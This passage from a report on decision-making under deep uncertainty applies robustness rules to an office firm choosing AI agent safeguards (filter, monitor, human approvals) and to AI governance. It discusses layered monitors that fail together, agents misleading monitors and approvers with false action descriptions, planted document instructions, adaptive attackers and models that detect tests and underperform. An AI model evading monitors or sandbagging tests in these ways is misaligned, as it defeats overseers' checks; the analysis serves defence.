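1. Expected loss: give each kind of year a probability *p*(*s*), and choose the package with the lowest Σ *p*(*s*) *L*(*a*, *s*).
2. Smallest worst case: find each package's highest loss, max *L*(*a*, *s*), and choose the package for which it is lowest.
3. Smallest maximum regret: calculate each package's regret in each kind of year, *R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min *L*(*b*, *s*), where the minimum is the lowest loss that any package *b* has in that year. Choose the package with the lowest maximum regret.
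4. Satisficing: set a threshold *T*, and choose the package that keeps *L*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *T* in the most kinds of year.

In an ordinary year, for example, Package C loses 8 points and Package A loses 1, so C's regret is 7. In the worst year, B loses 16 and C loses 10, so B's regret is 6.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with equal probabilities | 10.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | B |
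| Worst case | 20 | 16 | 10 | C |
| Maximum regret | 10 | 6 | 7 | B |
| Kinds of year with a loss of at most 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Kinds of year with a loss of at most 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |

The worst-case rule compares packages only by their worst years, so the firm would still choose C even if B lost nothing in the other three years. The result also depends on which bad years the managers thought of. If they added a year in which both conditions are common and employees approve every request without reading it, C would give little more protection than B but would still take up time. C might then lose 23 points and B 16, so the rule would select B.

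The result of satisficing depends on the threshold. If the firm can bear a loss of 6 points but not 8, B is the clear choice. If it can bear 8 but not 10, B and C tie. The firm should therefore use its budget or legal duties to set the threshold before anyone fills in the table, for the same reason it wrote down its failure threshold before the first test.

### Why the rules disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains such disagreements by breaking each rule into three steps. An analyst first decides whether to use the results themselves, the regrets, or a yes-or-no label for whether each result is acceptable. The analyst then selects which futures count, such as all of them or only the worst, and combines the selected values into one number, for example by averaging them. The worst-case and maximum-regret rules differ only in the first step, because both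 use a single future and have nothing to combine.

The researchers applied ten rules to three water-planning problems. They compared 72 plans for supplying Adelaide in 125 possible futures, 19 ways of controlling the level of Lake Como in 28 futures, and 11 flood plans for an imaginary Dutch river in 3,000 futures. For each pair of rules, they counted how often both rules ranked two options in the same order. The results for three of the rules in the office example were:

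| Pair of rules | Adelaide, water supply | Lake Como, flooding | Lake Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average and maximum regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and maximum regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Equal-weight average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

The figures for Adelaide are low because many of the plans did not meet demand in any year of the worst future. The worst-case rule therefore ranked them as equal, while the other rules could still separate them. The office firm would create the same problem if it recorded every serious leak as a loss of 20 points, regardless of size.

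Rules agree more often when one option does better than another in most futures and when their three steps are similar, especially the way an analyst combines the values. Some of the ten rules measure how an option's results are distributed, such as how sharply they cluster around the middle, rather than how good they are. In Adelaide, one of these rules agreed with the equal-weight average on only 9% of pairs. A firm that picks a rule from a software menu could easily choose one that doesn't measure how good the results are.

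McPhail and colleagues recommend matching the rule to the decision. Satisficing suits decisions with a hard limit, such as a city's need for enough water. Regret-based rules suit people worried about overspending on protection they turn out not to need. Rules that focus on extreme futures suit decisions where failure would be severe. The office firm has all three concerns, since a client's contract may forbid any leak, the finance director may resent paying people to approve harmless actions, and one bad leak could ruin the business.

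*How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) argues that analysts should use several measures instead of relying on a single rule, and finds it especially helpful to show an option's average separately from its spread. With equal weights, B loses 7.5 points on average, with losses ranging from 3 to 16, while C loses 8.5 on average, with losses ranging from 8 to 10. The managers can then debate whether C's smaller spread is worth losing an extra point a year on average, which is easier than debating the merits of maximum regret.

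### Layers that fail together

Package B loses less than C in three of the four kinds of year, so the choice between them depends on the fourth. B's loss there depends largely on how often the monitor misses the same harmful actions as the filter:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the filter missed)

If a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, one in 10,000 harmful actions gets past both. If the monitor misses half of what the filter misses, one in 200 gets past both, which is 50 times as many. Testing the two separately can't reveal the difference, because each misses 1% in either case.

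Many AI safety researchers accept that no single technique guarantees safety and propose using several at once, an approach they call defence in depth. If all the techniques fail under the same conditions, the extra ones add no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore compares seven techniques across seven failure modes to see how far their failures overlap.

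Two layers can fail together even if neither influences the other. For example, 2% of harmful actions might come late in very long tasks. If each layer misses 40% of those and 0.2% of the rest, it misses about 1% overall. If the layers' misses are also independent within each group, about 0.32% of all harmful actions get past both, 32 times what the firm would get by multiplying the two overall rates. Nearly all of these come late in very long tasks, so improving either layer on ordinary tasks would barely help. A check that works equally well at any task length, such as a list of approved e-mail addresses, could help a lot.

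The firm can measure dependence directly by running the monitor on harmful actions that the filter has already missed. If each layer misses 1% of harmful actions, the firm needs about 10,000 harmful test actions to collect 100 that the filter misses. If the layers are independent, the monitor should miss about one of those 100. If it misses 50, that is enough to show a serious problem without further testing.

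Human approval can also share weaknesses with the automated layers. If the monitor and the employee both rely on the agent's description of an action, one false sentence can mislead both. The firm should test employees on requests the monitor classified as harmless, and show them the action itself along with the agent's description.

Wrongly assuming that the layers fail independently could decide the comparison. If the firm had multiplied the layers' separate miss rates, it might have estimated B's loss in the worst year at 6 points instead of 16. B would then have appeared to lose less than C in every kind of year, and the managers would have seen no reason to consider approvals. To avoid this, they should take the losses in the table from tests of complete packages.

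### Bringing probability back

The expected losses above give each kind of year a probability of 25%, which none of the managers may believe. Following RDM, the firm has left probabilities until last, and can now calculate how likely the worst kind of year must be to change the choice. Let *q* be the probability of a year in which both conditions are common, and let the other three kinds of year be equally likely. The expected losses are then:

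- Package B: (14/3)(1 − *q*) + 16*q*
- Package C: 8(1 − *q*) + 10*q*

B and C are equally good when *q* is 5/14, or about 36%, and C is better above that. Two managers who put *q* at 5% and 25% can therefore both accept B. If they put it at 20% and 50%, they still have to argue, but only about whether *q* is above 36%.

The assumption that the other three kinds of year are equally likely also needs checking. The break-even value of *q* rises to about 45% if all the remaining probability goes to ordinary use, and falls to 25% if it all goes to untrusted text. So B beats C whenever *q* is below 25%, and C beats B whenever it is above 45%, however people divide the rest. Package A is the best choice if the probability of an ordinary year is above 75%, and is never the best if it is below two-thirds.

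RAND's study of policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in much the same way. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, describe how the analysts picked out the five uncertain inputs that mattered most to the choice and measured each policy's regret across many combinations of them. The choice between a carbon tax alone and a tax combined with subsidies then depended mainly on the probability of severe damage from climate change and the probability that the economy would behave as standard theory assumes.

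A break-even probability also depends on how people value the losses. If approvals account for 7 of Package C's points in every kind of year, and pauses by the monitor account for 2 of Package B's, then a manager who thinks staff time should count for half as much gets a break-even value of about 9% instead of 36%. Two people who seem to disagree about the future may therefore disagree about how much staff time should count. The firm should calculate the break-even value under each view of staff time before it asks anyone for a forecast.

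### Does satisficing avoid probabilities?

Supporters of RDM often recommend "robust satisficing", which means preferring an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. They mainly argue that a best guess about probabilities can be badly wrong, so an option that is ideal under that guess might be disastrous under another estimate that fits the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad take this argument seriously but raise two problems with the recommendation.

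One objection is that satisficing may rely on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. Saying that Package B is acceptable in three of the four kinds of year is useful only if the four count equally. Choosing the package that is acceptable in the most kinds of year is mathematically the same as giving each kind a 25% probability, scoring an acceptable result as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0, and choosing the highest expected score. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in their classic 1972 paper on robustness.

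The office table shows why the hidden weights matter. The managers could split the worst kind of year into two, one with planted instructions in the documents and one without, and enter the same losses for both. B would then be acceptable, at a threshold of 6, in 60% of the kinds of year instead of 75%. With equal weights, B's average loss would rise to 9.2 and C's to 8.8, so C would become the better choice without any new information. The same can happen in a computer study with thousands of futures, because the ranges analysts choose for each factor determine how many futures fall in each region.

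A supporter could reply by counting probability estimates instead of futures, and calling an option robust if its expected result is acceptable under most of the estimates that fit the evidence. However, if the firm also assigns probabilities to the estimates, they average out to a single estimate. A manager who thinks the right value of *q* is equally likely to be 10% or 60% in effect believes that it is 35%, and should choose B.

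Defenders can avoid this collapse by denying that any single estimate is correct. They might say that when evidence is vague, a reasonable person's opinion is vague too, and the whole set of estimates describes that opinion. The share of the set that favours an option is then not a probability, because the estimates are not rival possibilities of which exactly one is true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply also doesn't defend the more common practice of counting futures, since exactly one future will happen.

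The other problem is how to justify settling for an acceptable result when a better one is available. RDM's developers cite the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time should stop searching when they find a good enough option. His argument applies to options found one at a time, where each further search uses time or money. The office firm already has all three packages in front of it, so it can consider the third without any more searching. Taken literally, satisficing could even let the firm choose a package that is worse than another in every kind of year, as long as it stays below the threshold. A simple remedy is to treat the threshold as a minimum requirement and use other criteria to choose among the packages that meet it.

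Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to give a better justification for satisficing. They treat each reasonable probability estimate as a voter. Choosing the option that is best under the most estimates works like an ordinary election, in which similar candidates can split the vote. If 60% of the estimates favour a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone, the combined policy wins, but if it comes in two versions that each get 30%, the tax alone wins. Satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter may support every acceptable candidate, so similar options do not split the vote.

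This defence works only if the threshold is fixed. RDM studies often define an acceptable result as one with low regret, and regret depends on which other options are on the list. The maximum-regret rule has the same weakness. In the office example, B has the lowest maximum regret when all three packages are on the list. If the firm drops Package A, which none of the rules selected, C's maximum regret falls from 7 to 5 while B's stays at 6, and under this rule the firm should switch to C.

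RDM's developers defend regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish later. That is a fair point about managers, but Mogensen and Thorstad think consistency matters more. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it turned out that no policy could have prevented it. A fixed limit on harm is therefore easier to defend than a limit on regret when an AI safety measure's failure could be catastrophic.

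None of this shows that satisficing is the best rule, since other voting methods avoid split votes without needing a threshold. Experience does not settle the question either, because, as Mogensen and Thorstad note, these methods are too new, and the plans they have shaped too long-term, to have a record of success. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* says such methods can be understood either as standards for a correct decision or as procedures for reaching one. The lack of a record is a bigger problem for procedures, because people adopt them on the grounds that they work.

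In Mogensen and Thorstad's summary, the philosopher Casey Helgeson instead sees research on deep uncertainty as mainly about how to frame a decision, while decision theory concentrates on how to choose once the decision is framed. On this view, the office firm benefits most from finding the two scenarios, noticing that B and C differ mainly in the worst year, and calculating the break-even value, none of which requires it to accept satisficing. The managers must still judge whether *q* is above 36%, but they now do so openly instead of through the number of columns in a table.

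### Signposts and adaptive plans

The firm could start with Package B and switch to Package C during the year if conditions get worse. Suppose it needs two weeks to notice a bad year and eight weeks to train employees to handle approvals. If both conditions were common from the first day, it would use B for 10 of its 50 working weeks and C for the other 40. Its loss would be 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 10, or 11.2 points. In the other kinds of year, it would lose the same as if it used B all year.

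| Plan | Average loss, equal weights | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B all year | 7.5 | 16 | 6 |
| C all year | 8.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Start with B, switch to C if needed | 6.3 | 11.2 | 2 |

If the other three kinds of year are equally likely, using C all year now beats the adaptive plan only when *q* is above about 74%, so the managers who put *q* at 20% and 50% no longer need to settle their argument. The plan still has a slightly higher worst case than C, and it works only if the firm notices the change and acts on it.

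The firm therefore needs a signpost to monitor and a trigger, the value at which it will act. A suitable signpost is the number of tasks each week that fall within both scenarios. If 0.1% of the firm's 10,000 weekly tasks now fall within both, the normal number is 10. The firm might calculate that C becomes the better package at 40 a week. If the number could double during the eight weeks of training, the firm has to start training when it reaches 20, so the trigger is 20.

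Chance variation limits how low the trigger can be. With a true average of 10 a week, a trigger of 20 will cause a false alarm in about one week in 290, or roughly once every six years. A trigger of 16 would cause more than two false alarms a year, and if the true average doubled to 20 a week, it would detect the change less than a week sooner on average.

The loss table gives a rough estimate of the loss from both kinds of error. In an ordinary year, C's loss is 5 points higher than B's, so four weeks of unnecessary approvals add about 0.4 points. In the worst year, B's loss is 6 points higher than C's, so switching four weeks late adds about 0.5 points. On these figures, it isn't worth accepting two false alarms a year to switch a few days sooner. However, the averages don't reflect that the firm can cancel approvals the day after a false alarm but cannot recall a leaked contract. If a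 single leak could be ruinous, the firm should accept more false alarms or train its employees in advance so that it can switch within a day.

False alarms also do harm that the table omits. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that they damage an indicator's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding and careful data collection, indicators turn into occasional check-ins that give no warning. The plan should therefore name who checks the count, who can order the switch and how long the switch may take.

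### Developers' capability thresholds

The largest AI developers already use a similar kind of trigger. Mengesha lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each company tests what its models can do, for example in cyberattacks, and promises stricter safeguards once a model reaches a set level. Like the office firm's trigger, these thresholds link an observation to an action in advance, so people do not have to agree on when a dangerous model will arrive.

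A developer needs both capability thresholds and triggers like the office firm's, because they measure different things. A capability threshold concerns the model, while the office firm's trigger, the number of long tasks full of untrusted text, concerns the conditions in which people use it. Measuring capability can give an earlier warning, because a developer can do it before release. But it will not detect a change in use that makes an existing model more dangerous, and a model that detects a test may perform below its ability.

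Mengesha says the policies firmly commit companies to halting or withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, but a company can change such commitments. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A trigger gives outsiders little assurance if the company can revise the required response when carrying it out is about to hurt its business.

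The thresholds also treat each danger separately and deal mainly with the company's own actions. Mengesha gives examples that fall between the categories. In one, a cyberattack disrupts the safety procedures of a biology laboratory. In another, a model copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would have to work out a joint response during the crisis, without knowing what the others planned.

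### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel whose members change regularly. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for the scenarios that concern them. A plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two companies that each expect the other to shut down a service. Drills and real incidents would show which scenarios to add or revise.

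Companies have reasons to refuse. Preparation benefits everyone, but the company that slows down or pays for spare capacity bears the cost. Publishing a trigger also leaves a company less free to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would work only for triggers that an outsider can verify, so a company might respond by filing vague ones.

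Mengesha acknowledges several other weaknesses. The library could be too narrow to include the next crisis or too broad for anyone to prepare for. Organisations might file impressive plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, making others feel safer than they should. Companies could lobby to keep inconvenient scenarios out, and officials could add scenarios to extend their own powers. Mengesha argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, and that a first version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

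Nobody has tested the registry, but the Hugging Face incident suggests how it could help. If AI developers had filed plans to check their running evaluations whenever a partner reported an intrusion, OpenAI might have traced the break-in to its own agents within hours instead of four days. However, the library would first have needed a scenario in which a developer's own test agents attack another company.

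## How well deep-uncertainty methods carry over to AI

RDM grew out of debates about military planning, where opponents adapt. Analysts who use it in water and climate planning can usually make easier assumptions: they have a computer model they can run as often as they like, they can list the main uncertainties, the system changes slowly, and no opponent studies their plans. AI fits some of these assumptions better than water planning does, and others much worse.

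| Assumption | Water and climate planning | Aircraft and self-driving cars | Tests of one AI model | Models of AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model links conditions to results | Good for reservoirs, weaker for economies | Good for movement, weaker for drivers and pilots | Testers run the real system but simulate its surroundings | No accepted model |
| People can list the factors and their ranges | Mostly | For familiar situations | For tools and task length, hardly for wording | Ranges are huge and depend on definitions |
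| Nobody responds strategically | True of the weather, less so of governments | Mostly true | False if there are attackers or the model recognises tests | False |
| The system stays the same | For years or decades | Until the next software update | Often only for months | Rarely |
| Runs are cheap | Usually, once someone has built the model | In simulation | For single answers, less so for long tasks | Yes, once someone has built the model |

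### Running the system itself

A water agency's analysts compare 30-year plans by simulating them, because the agency can't try two plans over the same 30 years. Their conclusions therefore depend on the rules in the simulation. RAND's study of policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions simulated companies that chose between energy technologies and learned about new ones from each other. If real companies learn differently, every run of the simulation contains the same error.

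Testers of an AI model can avoid much of this problem. The office firm can make 50 copies of its agent, give them identical files, run them under different conditions and reset everything afterwards. It needs no theory of how agents behave, because it can watch the agent itself. Nobody can copy and reset a river or an economy, and a car maker can do so with the driving software but not with the road.

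The agent's surroundings are still simulated, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most tests examine a model in isolation, that tests of several agents together are underdeveloped, and that few tests involve representative numbers of people. The advantage is therefore greatest for the office firm's Package A, an output filter that the firm can copy along with the agent, and smallest for Package C, which relies on employees to approve actions. An employee who has read 200 approval requests may be less careful than at the start of the test, and the firm can't reset that employee.

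AI policy analysts can't run the real system. According to Ziosi and colleagues, nuclear engineers trace accidents back to their causes and forward to their possible consequences, but the equivalent work for the most capable AI models is "nascent" by comparison.

### Thousands of runs of a wrong model

Critics of these methods worry that a large number of runs makes a weak model look reliable. Suppose the office firm simulates 10,000 possible years and Package C does better than Package B in 8,000 of them. The sampling error on that 80% is less than one percentage point. But if the simulation wrongly assumes that employees read every request carefully, the real share could be far lower, and more runs wouldn't correct that error.

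Climate policy has already had a dispute of this kind over integrated assessment models, which analysts often use to judge what different technologies could contribute to climate goals. Workman et al. (2021) report that critics fault these models for neglecting deep uncertainty and differences in people's values. As a result, the models' scenarios for keeping warming below 2°C overwhelmingly depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. This agreement across hundreds of scenarios could come from assumptions that the models share, so it doesn't necessarily mean that large-scale removal is unavoidable.

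The usual reply is that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the runs are for. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) uses Steven Bankes's distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling. In consolidative modelling, analysts combine established knowledge into a single model that stands in for the real system, so an error in the model leads to an error in the answer. In exploratory modelling, they treat many models as plausible and examine how the conclusions change from one to another, so no single run has to be accurate.

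The strength of this reply depends on how varied the models are. Exploring 10,000 combinations of task length and tool errors does not help if every simulation assumes the same attentive employees. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes "model pluralism" a central feature of planning under deep uncertainty. The office firm could apply this by asking two teams to build simulations separately and looking first at where their results differ.

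Analysts can also search for cases that contradict their conclusion. RAND's climate researchers based their main finding on a few of their model's 30 uncertain inputs. They then used a program to search the other inputs for a plausible future that would overturn that finding. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing up the study and found none. This result is reassuring about the inputs, but the search could not have revealed a mistake in the model's rules, which all the runs shared.

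A firm testing a single AI agent can compare its simulation with the agent's real work within weeks. Someone modelling AI policy may have to wait years to make that comparison, and by then the policy may have changed the outcome.

### Listing factors and setting ranges

Water planners can start from long records of rainfall and river flow. AI testers can count steps and tool errors, but they have no natural scale for measuring differences in wording, such as those in the documents the office agent reads.

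Developers neglect some useful factors that are easy to list. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety policies focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The policies cover less systematically where people use the model and its "affordances", meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do. The office firm, for example, can list its agent's permissions and test the agent with and without each one.

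In AI policy, even the range of a single factor is hard to agree on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a large survey of experts, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some influential forecasting models also depend on quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain, for which estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

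RDM can cover a wide range of AGI arrival dates without anyone agreeing on their probabilities, but the choice of range affects the results. If analysts spread their cases evenly over arrival dates from 2027 to 2116, only about 4% will have AGI arriving before 2031. If the range ends in 2047, about 19% will. A policy that fails whenever AGI arrives early would look much more robust with the wider range. Analysts could avoid this by reporting each policy's performance separately for early and late arrival.

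### Opponents who adapt

Attackers study AI safety measures and can switch to attacks the testers left out. A drought, by contrast, does not become worse because an agency has prepared for a mild one. Other drivers react to a self-driving car, but few study its software to make it crash. Even without an attacker, an AI model can undermine the tests if it recognises them and behaves differently.

In the office firm's tests of Package B, half of the runs with long tasks and several tool errors failed, compared with 30% of those with mostly untrusted text and about 1% of the rest. An attacker who can influence the agent's tasks would aim for the first set of conditions and need two attempts on average for a failure. If the firm fixed that weakness, the attacker would switch to untrusted documents and need between three and four. If it fixed both, the attacker would need about 100 attempts under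 the remaining tested conditions, which gives the monitor and the staff many more chances to notice the attack.

Testing is therefore still useful against an opponent who adapts, as long as each attempt takes the attacker time or increases the risk of discovery. However, the figure of 100 attempts applies only to conditions the firm tested. If a weakness remains elsewhere, an attacker who finds it may again need only two attempts.

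Averaging results over conditions makes sense when chance determines the conditions, but an attacker chooses them. The firm should therefore look for the worst conditions that an attacker could realistically create for each package. It can also add measures that do not depend on recognising the attack. For example, an agent without permission to e-mail outsiders can't send them a contract directly, even if a planted document contains instructions to do so.

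Strategic responses cause a different problem in AI policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict, since a forecast of rapid progress may attract money and talent that speed progress up. They compare this with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Published policy models could have similar effects. A company that learned which indicator would trigger a new rule might keep that indicator just below the threshold.

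Analysts can include companies' responses in a simulation, but they have to guess how companies would behave under a rule that has never existed. They can treat this behavior as another uncertain factor and run the model with companies that obey the rule, move abroad, or follow its wording but not its intent, though a company could still respond in a way they didn't model.

### Results that expire

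A reservoir may stay in use for decades, so a study of how it performs in drought remains useful for a long time. AI models can change within months. The British government's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by November Gray Swan was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A new version may no longer fail in the scenarios found by testing the old one, and it may fail under conditions that the old one handled well.

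The failure rates and the limits of each scenario apply only to the model tested, but much of the work behind them can be reused. The office firm can keep its list of factors, its failure rule, its copy of the document system and its checks on the judge, and so repeat the tests quickly. If a run takes half an hour and the firm can do 50 at a time, 1,000 runs take ten hours. People need longer to read the failures, but the firm could still finish the whole analysis within days of an update.

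The firm should repeat all 1,000 runs, not just those inside the old scenarios. An update might fix the failures in long tasks but make the agent careless in short ones, and tests confined to the old scenarios would show only the improvement.

Policy analysis is harder to repeat at this speed, because people must revise the model and discuss the results again. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI starts to transform the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend choosing triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. Analysts could list such triggers beside their conclusions so readers know when to stop relying on those conclusions.

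### What a run costs

Lempert describes RDM as running a model thousands to millions of times. This is easy when each run takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. But even in water and climate planning, detailed models can be too slow for the most thorough analyses. Building a suitable model can also be so expensive that many organisations can't use RDM.

AI testers may not need to build a model, but they pay for every run. Suppose that one long task costs the office firm $2 in computing. Running 1,000 combinations of conditions 300 times each, enough to check every combination against its 1% limit, would cost $600,000 for each package. The firm could instead run each combination once and then repeat only the 20 most worrying ones 300 times, which would take 7,000 runs and cost $14,000. But this design could easily miss a combination that fails in one run out of 20.

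Tests that involve people are much more expensive. If each of the 7,000 runs of Package C produced ten approval requests, and each request took a minute to read, employees would spend almost 1,200 hours on them. Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic tests are often slow and costly, especially when they need many qualified participants. The firm could use real employees for a few hundred runs and a simple model of their behaviour for the rest, but the results for Package C would then depend partly on that model.

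### Whether RDM improves decisions

Similarity between AI and water planning is a weak argument for using RDM in AI unless RDM works in water planning, and the evidence that it does is limited. Its developers report that it helped the parties sharing the Colorado River, who disagreed about how to manage it, to agree on the threats to their water supply and on plans that could adapt to those threats. Four North Carolina cities with different goals used a related method to coordinate their water plans.

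These cases show that people with conflicting interests can use the results. They don't show that the parties made better decisions than they would have with another method, because nobody can observe the same river basin planned in two ways. RDM's developers also had an interest in the outcome. Researchers have run some laboratory studies and field experiments on parts of the method, such as how people use its scenarios and charts, but the developers themselves say it needs much more evaluation.

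Researchers could gather some of this evidence sooner in AI. It may take decades to learn whether a reservoir plan worked, but the office agent completes 500,000 tasks a year. Researchers could recruit 40 similar firms and randomly assign half to choose their safety measures with RDM and half to use their normal process. Suppose the firms using their normal process averaged five serious failures each in a year and the firms using RDM averaged three, for totals of 100 and 60. If the failures were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 such trials.

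Real failures would probably not be independent, because one careless firm could account for many of them. The researchers might therefore need more firms. They would also learn little from the trial about disasters too rare to occur in any of the 40 firms during the year. But the trial would test whether the method improves ordinary decisions about AI.

### Proposals for AI policy

Several writers have proposed using these methods for AI policy. *Rebooting AI Governance*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2023, suggests an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate companies, regulators and members of the public follow their own rules and affect one another. The proposed analysis follows the RDM cycle but uses a search program to find new policies. For each future in which existing policies do badly, the program looks for combinations of policies that can't be improved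 on one goal without doing worse on another. Analysts then test these combinations in tens of thousands of other futures.

The proposal sketches two uses: making AI systems fair to different groups of people and reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. It calls these sketches very rough and reports no results. It also warns against building on standard economic models that assume perfect foresight, because companies and governments might panic or be taken by surprise if AI advanced quickly.

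A reader compared the idea with MTAIR, a project to turn a map of hypotheses about AI risk into a model that calculates probabilities, such as the chance of a particular catastrophe. Such a map could supply the structure of the simulation, and RDM could then test policies without first requiring experts to agree on every probability.

Another reader accepted the need for better methods under uncertainty but doubted that they help when people's values conflict. The reader argued that some values will have to lose, so analysts might as well combine all the goals into one score. Keeping the goals separate shows the people who lose what they are giving up, which a single score hides in its weights, although it does not remove the conflict.

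A 2026 proposal gives more practical detail, suggesting that someone build a shared model of AI policy that think tanks could adapt, or set up a consultancy to adapt it for them. Its author had seen no computational exploratory modelling of AI governance. In one example, a conflict over Taiwan's chip factories, three kinds of Chinese attack and four possible outcomes for the factories make 12 combinations, before accounting for how the American and Dutch governments have prepared.

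The author also warns that if several think tanks use the same base model, they may all miss the same problem, and that AI companies could run a public version to predict what the think tanks will do. The author thinks a hidden flaw is unlikely to lead to catastrophic advice, because experts would notice a suspicious result. That is too optimistic, since a flaw that produces the answer the experts already expected would not look suspicious.

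*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a similar case for simulation, calling it one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommending that governments use it to test rules before adopting them. It concedes that such models are simplified but argues that they help reveal unintended consequences. Mengesha also cites RDM but proposes a registry of planned responses, not a model.

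None of these works reports a completed RDM analysis of AI policy with a working model, so there are no findings to judge. The closest work may be in cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues for estimating how much AI adds to a risk. Analysts choose a typical form of attack, divide it into stages, and estimate how often it succeeds and how much damage it does without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each stage, and combine the estimates. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk.

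These models could supply the missing link between conditions and results. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attacks that criminals attempt on small companies by between one and ten, and the success rate by between one and three. There would then be between one and 30 times as many successful attacks. An RDM analysis could compare two policies, such as stricter limits on AI models and free security software for small companies, across this whole range and find the conditions under which each fails.

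The ranges would have to allow for AI helping defenders as well as attackers. If better defences could cut the success rate to a third of its old level, the number of successful attacks could be anywhere from a third of the old number to 30 times as many. If the ranges started at the old levels, the analysis would leave out every future in which AI makes companies safer.

Independent researchers should also check such models. Sarma and colleagues found that the influential models of AI progress usually came from one person or team, and that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. They recommend the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate and economic models receive. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their own report, which the researchers directed, fact-checked and revised.

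### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers face a related problem with terrorism, because large attacks are too rare for past losses to be a reliable guide. For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Insurers can get a useful number from an invented attack because much of the calculation does not depend on history. Suppose an insurer covers $2 billion of property around a particular station, and engineers estimate that a bomb there would destroy 40% of its value. The loss would be $800 million, however likely the attack is. To set a premium, the insurer also needs a probability. If the owners together pay $4 million a year for this cover, the insurer breaks even, before other costs, when the annual chance of the attack is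 one in 200. People who disagree about the probability can at least see which one the premium implies, as the office firm's managers could with their break-even value.

For AI, even the first part of the calculation is difficult. An insurer knows where a building is, but it may not know which of its customers depend on a particular AI model, or what they allow the model to do. Ziosi and colleagues report that data on where and how people use models is limited and often comes from voluntary reports and surveys. Requiring insurers to price an AI disaster could be worthwhile even if their first estimates were poor, because they would have to ask their customers for this information.

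AI losses may also hit many customers at once. Suppose that 10,000 firms use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year because of it. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms will claim each year, and the total will rarely exceed $13 million. If the failures instead come from a faulty update that hits every firm on the same day, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer that had set aside $13 million would go bankrupt in the year of the faulty update.

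Terrorism is a better comparison for AI than storms or earthquakes, because terrorists also choose their targets and can avoid the protected ones. An insurer that has estimated the cost of a bombing at a station still knows little about the cost of an attack on a port. The comparison is weaker in that terrorism insurers have a federal guarantee against the largest losses. Without a similar guarantee for AI, insurers might respond to a high loss estimate by excluding AI from their policies.
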